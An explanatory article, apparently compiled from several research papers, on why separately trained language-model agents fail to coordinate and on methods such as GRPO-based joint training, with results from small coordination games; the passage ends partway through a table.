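# Training language models to coordinate with other agents

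## How language models are trained and what coordination means

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It becomes an agent when it is given a goal and tools and run over many steps, so that it can search, write code or send messages. Companies and researchers now often run several agents on one job, and agents from different developers have begun to interact. Training for coordination means changing the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so that each agent's actions fit with those of the others.

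Papers on training language models to coordinate usually begin by saying that most models have had no such training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that most language models "are pretrained independently and not specifically optimized for coordination". Earlier the same year, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MAPoRL2* that models can follow the steps of collaboration, but nobody explicitly trained them to collaborate well. In products, developers often got agents to coordinate by writing fixed roles for them into the prompts, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

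None of the three measured how common coordination training is. Liu and Park and their co-authors use the claim to motivate a training method they propose. The claim is also becoming outdated. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, acknowledge that providers may already optimise their models to work with copies of themselves, for instance as sub-agents, which carry out parts of a task that another agent hands them. The claim is a fair description of the usual training recipe, but it is less certain to hold for the newest commercial models.

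### The stages of training

The meaning of "independently" depends on the stage of training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and code for every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, with a big collection of academic PDFs. Such text contains plenty of conversation and joint work between people, so a model can learn a good deal about what cooperation looks like. But the text is finished before the model sees it, so no speaker in a transcript reacts to the model's guess. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes models as having "never experienced genuine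 multi-party interaction".

Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for a phase between pretraining and post-training, with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents as typical aims. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, including instructions and written-out reasoning. A developer could add records of agents working together during midtraining. The model would then know more about teamwork, but it would still be predicting a record, and the agents in the record would not respond to it.

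In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoner. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives scores for them. Reinforcement learning is the first stage in which the model gets feedback on what it does, usually from a program that checks its answers. At this stage, training a model "independently" means that its score depends only on its own answer and that no other agent is learning at the same time.

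Pretraining takes up most of the time needed to train a language model. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including roughly nine days of post-training and a day and a half of midtraining. This partly explains why researchers tend to work with models that are already pretrained. A university group can download a finished model and train it further, but repeating pretraining with other agents in the loop would take far more computing and require interaction data that nobody has collected at the scale of the web. "Pretraining for coordination" therefore usually describes something researchers hope to do. Liu and colleagues start from pretrained models, and Park and colleagues call their method "post-co-training" after the stage at which it takes place.

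Larger models do not reliably make up for the missing training. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that, among models with downloadable weights, coordination did not rise steadily with parameter count, even within one model family. Based on this pattern, the paper suggests that post-training, reasoning and the use of communication may matter, but it did not isolate the effect of any of them.

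### Policy, reward and GRPO

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has seen. For a language model, the policy is the network, which takes the question and the tokens written so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more probable.

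The method that recurs throughout this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a single model solving maths problems. The trainer has the model answer the same question many times (64 times in the original work) and scores every answer. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

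Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i and n is the number of answers. The update makes tokens more likely if their answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

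The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the example, this turns 0.75 into about 1.73. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It removes the division, which leaves the formula above.

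With either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because there is no difference between them to compare. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of such groups at 44% for eight attempts per problem, on a collection of 215,608 maths problems. The share can be higher in tasks for several agents. If success needs two agents to make the right move at once, and each independently makes it one time in ten, they succeed together one time in a hundred, and about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

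A single agent makes all eight attempts, each without access to the others, and the trainer only compares their scores afterwards. Liu and colleagues adapt the method to a team by applying the same subtraction to the score of a joint answer.

### Shared goals, mixed goals and strangers

Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase share one goal. They succeed or fail together, so neither can do well at the other's expense. The same is true of two agents that each write half of a program, provided they are judged only on whether the whole program works.

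People who share a kitchen have partly conflicting goals. They all want it clean, but each would rather someone else cleaned it. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting. Cooperating in such a setting means acting for the joint benefit even when an agent could gain by leaving the work to others, so an agent may know what would be best for the group and still not do it.

Coordination is also difficult when partners come from different developers. Hayler and colleagues give the example of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to get past one another on the same roads. The cars share the goal of avoiding a crash, but each company developed its system separately, so they may not have learned the same habits. Hayler and colleagues also mention software tools such as Cursor, where agents that run on different companies' models work on the same code. Partners from different developers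 may share a goal, as the cars mostly do, or have competing ones, as when a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's.

### The formal models

The standard mathematical description of a team with one goal is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it by the nine components below. The right-hand column gives their counterparts in Liu and colleagues' version for language models.

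| Component | Definition | For language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A finite set of decision-makers | The models, each with its own policy |
| States | The possible true situations, with a probability for each at the start | The parts of the situation that the reward can take into account, plus the user's own state, which it cannot |
| Actions | The choices open to each agent; one choice from every agent makes a joint action | A complete written response |
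| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | How the user and outside systems change after the responses |
| Reward function | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | A score from fixed rules or from a trained reward model |
| Observations | What each agent can perceive | The agent's prompt, a partial and noisy view of the state |
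| Observation function | The probability of each set of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to | Not specified separately; changes reach the agents through their next prompts |
| Horizon | The number of steps before the process ends | The limit on turns in the dialogue |
| Discount factor | A number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | Absent; rewards from every turn count equally |

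A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent. The problem is called "decentralised" because each agent's policy can use only that agent's own history of actions and observations. This restriction makes the problem very hard. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can have seven different observation histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible fixed policies, and the pair has 16,384. Over five steps, the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Practical methods do not search all of these, but Amato notes that the worst-case difficulty of finding the best joint policy is essentially doubly exponential.

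Coordination would be much easier if agents could share every observation at every step, instantly and without error, because they could then plan as though they were one agent. Language agents can talk to each other, which earlier learning agents often could not, but messages take time to write and read and fill up the recipient's limited context, so agents still have to decide what is worth passing on.

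Agents with partly conflicting goals can be modelled with a partially observable stochastic game. This has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent has its own reward function; a Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all those functions are identical. When agents share one reward, the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total. With separate rewards, there is no such obvious target for training, because a joint policy that is better for one agent may be worse for another, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Real training set-ups can fall in between. Park and colleagues, for instance, use rewards that are "aligned but not fully identical across agents", which strictly makes their problem a stochastic game even though the agents are working on the same question.

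### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

Neither model covers where the policies came from, which is the main difficulty for partners from different developers. A convention is an arbitrary rule that works only if all the agents follow it. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Even a highly competent agent may have no way to work out which convention a stranger follows.

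*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to show the problem of coordinating with strangers. Two players who cannot communicate each pick one of ten levers, and they score a point if they pick the same one. Strangers can do no better than guess, which scores 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, it is the only one that stands out. Two strangers who both see this can choose it and score 0.9, while guessing among the other nine would score about 0.11. Agents that train together have no reason to choose it, so they settle on one of the full-value levers and score 1.0 with each other. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, the agents failed entirely to coordinate.

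In self-play, which can be used for both training and testing, an agent plays with itself or with the partner it trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs or, with language models, two different models. Because the two players may have different roles in the game, Hayler and colleagues compute the cross-play score by averaging the results from both role assignments. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score suggests that the agents rely on conventions that strangers do not share. Zero-shot coordination is the task of doing well in cross-play at the first meeting, with no prior communication or further training.

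Language models can also follow conflicting conventions, even though they learn from much the same human text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different providers often give the same wrong answers to test questions, and that the more accurate models agree in their errors more, but this does not mean that they share conventions. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, a player can use a light to signal to its partner whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for "cat", but GPT-5.2, as the partner, read it as "dog". Both models described their choice in their written reasoning as the usual or natural one.

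### The forecast that models would learn to coordinate

In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that hand-written roles would give way to models trained to start and coordinate as many copies of themselves as a task needs. Its main example of hand-written roles was Claude Research, a system from the AI company Anthropic in which several copies of the Claude model look things up in parallel. Anthropic's prompts specified the roles, such as a sub-agent for citations, and how many agents to start. Epoch AI compared these instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to prompts to get better reasoning until later training made it unnecessary. It expected developers to spend part of their growing computing budgets on training copies to interact, so that the agents could decide for themselves how to split a task and settle conflicts.

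The case for using many agents was strong. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Research did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4, and parallel work cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. These figures are weak evidence about coordination training, though, because the system ran on hand-written prompts and used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Epoch AI itself attributes many of the gains from such systems to their higher token use. The claim that training agents together will help more rests instead on the comparison with earlier prompting tricks and on how computing power and trial and error have generally fared against hand-built rules.

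Epoch AI named two limits. The first is that extra tokens cost money, and customers may prefer a cheaper, somewhat worse answer, particularly in consumer products. Epoch AI expected coding and other valuable work to justify the expense. The second is that large gains come only on tasks that divide into parts with little shared context. Epoch AI called the fraction of tasks that divide this way "an open problem", but believed that most economically relevant tasks do. Much of its argument depends on this belief, which it did not support with a count of tasks.

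The forecast covered one to two years, ending in August 2027, and was mostly about agents from one provider or working for one user. Epoch AI considered agents from different labs with competing interests much harder to predict.

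## Theoretical reasons why models trained separately may fail to coordinate

A capable model may not work well with others without special training, for three reasons: training data contain very little interaction between agents, the training objective doesn't account for how a partner will respond, and agents that learn side by side can settle on a poor way of working together. The third problem matters even to developers who train their agents together.

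### Training data

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining corpora usually contain "almost no agent interactions", and gives the corpus behind NVIDIA's Nemotron models as an example. "Agent interactions" here means records of a model working with tools, so records of several models working together must be rarer still.

Midtraining adds agent records, but most show only one agent working. NVIDIA's recipe, unusually, gives the full data mix. In its longest run, agent records made up 10% of the 500 billion tokens and came from a collection of more than a million recorded agent sessions, totaling 39.4 billion tokens. The records cover software engineering, command-line work, web search and general tool use. In an early snapshot, the ten most common tools ran commands, read and edited files, searched the web or kept a to-do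 list, and the description of the data mentions no exchanges between agents. A model can learn from such records how to run a test and fix an error, but probably not what to do when another agent has changed the same file.

An experiment by Singhal and colleagues supports the premise that models get better at a kind of work when they are trained on records of it, though it did not involve teams. They midtrained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with agent records and once without, and then gave both versions and the original model identical fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the original model solved 59.7%, the version without agent records 60.5% and the version with them 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

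Very few published studies pretrain or midtrain a language model on interaction between agents. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. The researchers had a language model invent a process that could have produced each of about 300,000 public code repositories. In these records, a main agent plans the project and hands each file to a sub-agent, which reads any other files it needs and writes the file it was assigned. The simulated records total 4 billion tokens. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on 20 billion tokens, 12% of which (2.4 billion) came from these records. NVIDIA's longest run used about twenty times as many tokens of single-agent records.

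The trained model scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, against 34.8% for a model trained on the raw code. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether it worked better with other agents, which was not their aim. A model would also learn little about this from the records. One model wrote all the parts, the sub-agents worked one after another, and the real repository supplied the final code, so no agent had to repair another's mistake. Companies that keep their data private may have gone further, but the public example contains a few billion tokens.

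*CoEvoke* (2026), which presents a framework for gathering records of multi-agent work, argues that ordinary runs can omit the steps agents most need to learn from, such as diagnosing an error, giving specific feedback and deciding what to revise. When the first draft is right, for example, agents have no error to correct. Collecting more records would not be enough if they also lacked these steps.

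### The training objective

Suppose a developer had plenty of such records. The model would still learn from them by predicting text. *TrajLong* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as follows for midtraining on agent records:

L = −(1/M) Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that count towards the loss and 0 for the rest, and M is the number that count. Setting every mₜ to 1 gives the ordinary pretraining loss. The formula has no term for a partner's response, because the recorded text is fixed and does not change with the model's output.

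The reward of a model that trains alone with reinforcement learning has no such term either. In a team, however, the value of an action a depends on the partner:

V(a) = Σ_b q(b) R(a, b)

The team's reward depends on both the agent's action and its partner's. Training a model separately does not reward it for estimating how likely its partner is to take each action, or for behaving in a way that a partner can easily predict.

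One might reply that human text is full of cooperation. To predict the next line of a dialogue, a model has to predict how one person responds to another, so it learns something like q for human partners. For example, 40.8% of NVIDIA's midtraining mix consists of proposed code changes, with linked reports and reviewers' discussions where available.

This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Predicting text can teach a model how people respond, but it does not train the model to choose its own words based on the response they will get, and a language model may respond differently from a person. NVIDIA's results are also weak evidence that human records cannot fully replace agent records. The version trained on the human discussions without the agent records gained less than one point on SWE-bench Verified, although this was a test of a single agent.

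Common practice in midtraining also removes some of the chances to learn how others respond. Singhal and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both leave tool responses out of the loss, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them. In Zeng's example record, these responses include the sub-agent's report to the main agent. NVIDIA left them out because, in a test with an earlier fine-tuning recipe, including them lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 37.8% to 27.5%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that long, noisy outputs such as file dumps and test logs took capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. Messages from a partner might be more useful to predict, but the test did not cover them.

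Another reply is that models can adapt to a partner during a conversation, with no change to their weights. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version of this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, and no further training. The first copy wrote a helper function, and the second wrote the main function that was supposed to use it. When they worked at the same time without communicating, their code passed 42.5% of the HumanEval tests. When each then saw the other's first attempt and revised its own, their code passed 41.2%. It passed 56.4% when the second copy waited for the helper function before writing the main one.

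Liu and colleagues explain that each agent adapted to the other's previous version, so their revisions could stop matching, as when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. Seeing the partner's work helped when only one agent had to adapt. The models were tiny by current standards, and a stronger model might anticipate the problem and suggest that only one of them revise.

### Learning at the same time

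Training the agents together is the obvious remedy, but the simplest version can fail because each agent's partners are also learning. In this version, the agents are called independent learners, and each uses an ordinary single-agent method and treats the others as part of its environment. Amato explains that each agent would face a normal single-agent problem if its partners' policies stayed fixed. Because those policies change, an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later, even though the task is the same. This is called non-stationarity, and it can break methods that work well for one agent. For example, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, may never converge.

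*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) used a small "climbing game" to show what can happen even when learning settles. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the number in the table for that pair of actions. They do not know the numbers in advance and have to learn from repeated play.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
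|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Column average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best result is 11, when both players choose their first action. But at the start of learning, each player's partner acts roughly at random. With a random partner, the first action earns −6.33 on average, and only the third has a positive average for either player. Both players therefore choose their third action and receive 5. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation, in which agents reject an action that is excellent with the right partner because it does badly on average.

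The players can improve on 5 by changing their actions one at a time. Against column 3, rows 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 6 and 5, so the row player moves to row 2 and both receive 6. Against row 2, columns 1, 2 and 3 give −30, 7 and 6, so the column player moves to column 2 and both receive 7. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own action. If one player alone switches to the first action, both get −30, and if one alone switches to the third, both get 0 or 6. The pair of first actions is also an equilibrium, but both players would have to switch at the same time to reach it. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the learners went from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there.

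Some learners do not reach 7. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that with both methods it compared on this game, the players ended up choosing their third actions, worth 5, although the row player could have got 6 by switching to row 2. The row player had probably almost stopped trying row 2 by the time the column player settled on column 3.

More information about the partner does not necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier also studied learners that observe the partner's choices and estimate the value of every combination of actions. These did little better than independent learners, because they still rated each of their own actions by its expected reward given what the partner was likely to do. Such a learner can correctly estimate that the first actions together give a reward of 11 and still avoid them.

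Unlike these learners, two language models could simply choose the option worth 11 if both could read the table. But real tasks do not come with such a table, and agents often have to find out by trial what a division of labour is worth.

Pretrained models also do not start at random. Suppose each player expects the other to choose its first action with probability p and to split the rest evenly between the other two. The first action is then best for the row player when p is above about 61%, and for the column player when p is above about 65%. If pretraining has made both models strongly favour the first action, ordinary learning can lead them to the payoff of 11. If it has left them unsure, the risk of −30 outweighs the possible gain. The climbing game therefore shows that models can settle on a worse outcome, but not how often language models do so.

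Penalties for mismatched actions can also lead learners to settle for a worse outcome. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two combinations of actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and some mismatches carry a penalty. The learners became less likely to reach 10 as the penalty grew, and with a penalty of 100 they were almost certain to end at 2.

One remedy is to make the learners optimistic. Distributed Q-learning, which Amato describes, never lowers its estimate of an action after a bad result, on the assumption that the partner made a mistake. In the climbing game, both players would value the first action at 11. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applied a related idea to methods that adjust the policy directly, as GRPO does. The optimistic method reached the best outcome, while the same method without optimism stopped at a worse one.

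Optimistic learning works less well when rewards are partly random. If an action gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an optimistic learner would value it at 20, though its average reward is 2. Hysteretic Q-learning compromises by lowering its estimates after bad results more slowly than it raises them after good ones. Random variation in rewards is a practical concern for language models because a trained reward model may give different scores to equally good answers.

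### What a shared reward fixes

The players in the climbing game always receive the same reward, so conflicting interests do not cause their failure. A shared reward removes such conflicts, including the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but it does not determine which equilibrium the agents choose.

Separately trained agents can fail to coordinate even when the equilibria are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's simplest game, two players receive 10 if their actions match and 0 if they do not. The learners soon coordinated, settling on each of the two matching pairs in about half the trials. Agents from different trials would therefore mismatch about half the time, the same problem that the lever game illustrates.

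Liu and colleagues argue that a team of language models should be modelled as a Dec-POMDP, with one reward for everyone, and not as a stochastic game, with a reward for each agent. They show how the same team result can be split into individual rewards in a harmless way and a harmful way:

| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Team total | Harmless split | Harmful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
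| First, second | 7 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 6 |
| Second, first | 7 | 4 and 3 | 6 and 1 |
| Second, second | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the harmless split, each agent does best to choose its first action, and the team gets 10. With the harmful split, an agent can raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching, but the team's total falls from 10 to 7. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which only one agent switches, worth 7 to the team, and one in which both agents choose at random with equal odds, worth 6 on average. A developer who designs individual rewards could create such an incentive by accident. Liu and colleagues note that good splits become harder to design with more agents and longer tasks.

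This is a good argument against careless individual rewards, but it does not show that training with a shared reward will find the best solution. Liu and colleagues compare the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP with the equilibria of a stochastic game, but a learning algorithm may not find that policy. The climbing game is a Dec-POMDP with a single step, and its learners get stuck at a payoff of 7. Liu's game is easy with a shared reward because the first action is better whatever the partner does. The argument also assumes that the team has one goal, which is often untrue of agents that work for different people.

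A shared reward also makes credit assignment harder. Suppose two agents each write half of a program, and both receive a reward of 1 if it works and 0 otherwise. In eight attempts, the first agent writes a correct half four times, and in two of those the second agent's half is also correct. The average reward is 0.25. If the trainer subtracts this average from each reward to get the advantage for both agents, two of the first agent's correct halves get an advantage of 0.75 and the other two get −0.25. The update discourages the latter two because the partner's half was wrong. Correct halves still average 0.25, against −0.25 for wrong ones, so the agent learns in the right direction, but with more noise than it would if trained alone.

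### Which convergence guarantees hold

Liu and colleagues write that agents trained independently on individual rewards are not guaranteed to converge, so their policies may never settle. Agents that share a reward have some guarantees, but these are weaker than those for a single agent. The table combines results from Claus and Boutilier with others that Amato reviews.

| Setting | Method | What theory guarantees |
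|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | Q-learning | The best policy |
| A team playing a repeated one-step game | Q-learning by each agent | An equilibrium, but not always the best one |
| A team that sees the full state, with no randomness in the task | Distributed Q-learning that also stores the best actions found | The best joint policy |
| A team with partial observations | Independent Q-learning | No general guarantee; it may not converge |
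| A team with partial observations | Independent policy gradients | A local optimum, under mild assumptions |

All of these results hold only under certain conditions. Claus and Boutilier's result requires each agent to keep trying every action while its overall rate of experimenting falls towards zero. They caution that the guarantee may have little practical use in complicated games, because agents that experiment less and less take a long time to abandon a poor strategy.

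Independent policy gradients most closely match how developers train language models, since GRPO is a policy-gradient method. A local optimum is a joint policy that no small change can improve, such as the one that yields a reward of 7 in the climbing game. Amato knows of no algorithm guaranteed to find the best joint policy when agents have only partial observations, as language agents with separate prompts usually do.

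### Centralised training with decentralised execution

The most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and sometimes the true state of the task. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

The extra information often goes into a centralised critic, a separate network that estimates how well the whole team will do. The trainer can discard the critic after training. It can make learning steadier, but it does not solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium, because each agent must still choose its action without knowing what its partner will do at that moment.

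With language models, a critic would have to evaluate combinations of long texts, and Liu and colleagues argue that standard critics scale badly to so many possibilities. Their adaptation of GRPO keeps training centralised but replaces the critic with the group's average score.

A fully centralised system, in which one controller chooses every action, would avoid the problem of separate decisions. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten options each have 100,000 possible joint actions.

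Centralised training requires someone to control all the agents before deployment. A developer can do this with copies of its own model or with downloaded models. *Large Language Models over Networks* points out that joint training presumes a fixed team, while agents on a network often belong to different owners. Competing companies would have to include each other's agents in their training. If they refuse, each has to prepare its agent for partners it cannot train with.

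## Controlled tests of general-purpose models in coordination games

Researchers can test how well separately trained models coordinate by having them play games with a known best outcome. In an early example, *LLM-Coordination* (2023), Agashe and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 on cooperative games including Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The models did well when the right move followed from the state of the game, and worse when they had to work out what a partner knew or intended.

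The language models in this section had all finished post-training, and the researchers did not change their weights. A low score means that a model's training did not prepare it for the task, but the model may still have been trained to coordinate, since developers rarely disclose whether they trained a model with other agents. Small games can isolate a single fault, but they do not show how often that fault causes trouble in real work.

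### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine small games, each built around one difficulty. The simplest is Cat and Dog, the game in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave opposite meanings to the same light. One player, Alice, sees an animal that a wall hides from the other player, Bob. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for a reward of 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and earn 0.5. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

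Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Suppose instead that Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, and let p be the probability that he reads the signal as she meant it. The expected reward is then:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.75. For strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning, p is 0.5, so signalling earns them nothing on average, which is worse than ending the game at once. Bob needs much less confidence than Alice. Once he has seen a signal, guessing is better than declining if p is above 0.525. Bob will therefore guess even if he leans only slightly towards one meaning, so it is mostly up to Alice to avoid the risk.

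Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position. The prompts explained cross-play and instructed the models to do well in it, but most models still used the light. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information. If Bob guesses, he will be right half the time and the average reward will be 0. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 over 100 games. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about three quarters of cases and averaged 4.50 with a copy of itself.

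Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and Olmo 3 32B Think, made the best choices. They nearly always removed the wall and, as Bob, declined to guess when they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, did far worse than Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion. But the small models' good play was fragile. When the researchers translated the rules into German, which does not change the rewards, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point.

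Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was a copy of the same model. This could make signalling likely to work, because a model that always prefers the same meaning for a signal will agree with its copy. Most models had no consistent preference, and their play got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both cats and dogs. The two small models removed the wall only about half the time when the animal was a dog, down from over 95%.

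More reasoning had a mixed effect. The table shows how often three newer models, playing Alice, removed the wall at different settings.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

All three improved with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol remained far below the older GPT-5.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini's average score, however, fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a convention that their partner would share. Developers therefore cannot count on a more capable model or longer reasoning to fix this fault.

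### The other games

The table below gives failure rates for two copies of the same model, prompted afresh for every move. A failure is a very low score, such as a total of 0 or less in Cat and Dog.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Avoid relying on a signal with no agreed meaning | 53% | 9% |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Settle on a signal's meaning over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
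| Ad Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but the sender cannot see which signal its button produces | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the only signalling scheme that always earns the full reward | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Pick one of two equally good schemes, or a safe option worth 8 out of 10 | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Take turns crossing a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
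| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that is too narrow for two at one point | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet at a rewarded cell | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, though each player sees the levers numbered differently | 2% | 2% |

Because both players were the same model, these figures don't measure mismatches between different models. Hayler and colleagues measured those more widely with "code agents". Each of five models wrote programs that played both roles, Alice and Bob, and the researchers then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob. In Cat and Dog, the two halves of one program averaged 9.75 together. Programs written separately by the same model averaged 2.41, and programs by different models averaged −0.51. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 when paired with one another, although the second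 figure comes from only three pairs of programs.

Many of these programs relied on alphabetical order but ordered the words differently. Some put "cat" before "dog" and, wrongly, "on" before "off", so they used "on" to mean a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant a cat. Translation would also break the alphabetical rule, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

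Labels can also help agents coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 because they all matched A with 1 and C with 2. Earlier zero-shot methods ignore such labels and choose the safe option, which scores 8. But labels can hurt coordination when they conflict with the rewards. In another game, one lever had a slightly higher reward than the rest and a different lever had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs. Each rule is sensible, but the two models would fail to coordinate if paired.

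General-purpose models have one clear advantage over agents that learn by trial and error: they can read the rules. Hayler and colleagues tested them on a game with a trap similar to the one in the climbing game, where neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone. In earlier research, two standard multi-agent learning algorithms usually got stuck there, but the language models reasoned their way to the best joint strategy. On a reduced version of Hanabi, however, the language models scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 points that agents trained on the game had reached. Most of their failures again came from mismatched conventions. Often the player who received a hint wrongly assumed it was being told to play every card the hint pointed to.

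### A shared instruction instead of training

If models fail because they assume conventions that their partners do not share, a developer might tell them not to make such assumptions. Hayler and colleagues call such an instruction a coordination-friendly definition. It is a short text about coordination in general, rather than any particular game, that independent developers would all agree to put in their agents' prompts. It is the main alternative to training, since it takes almost no resources and works on models whose weights a developer cannot change.

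The hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent must check whether a different signalling convention would work equally well, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, "on means dog" would work as well as "on means cat", so Alice removes the wall. With this instruction, every pair of models that Hayler and colleagues tested as text agents earned the guaranteed 5.

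Adding the definition lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Average scores improved less often. For GPT-5.2 they rose in three games and fell in six, although most changes were small. The table shows results for five of the games before and after the researchers added the definition.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: score | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | GPT-5.2: score | GPT-5.2: failures |
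|---|---|---|---|---|
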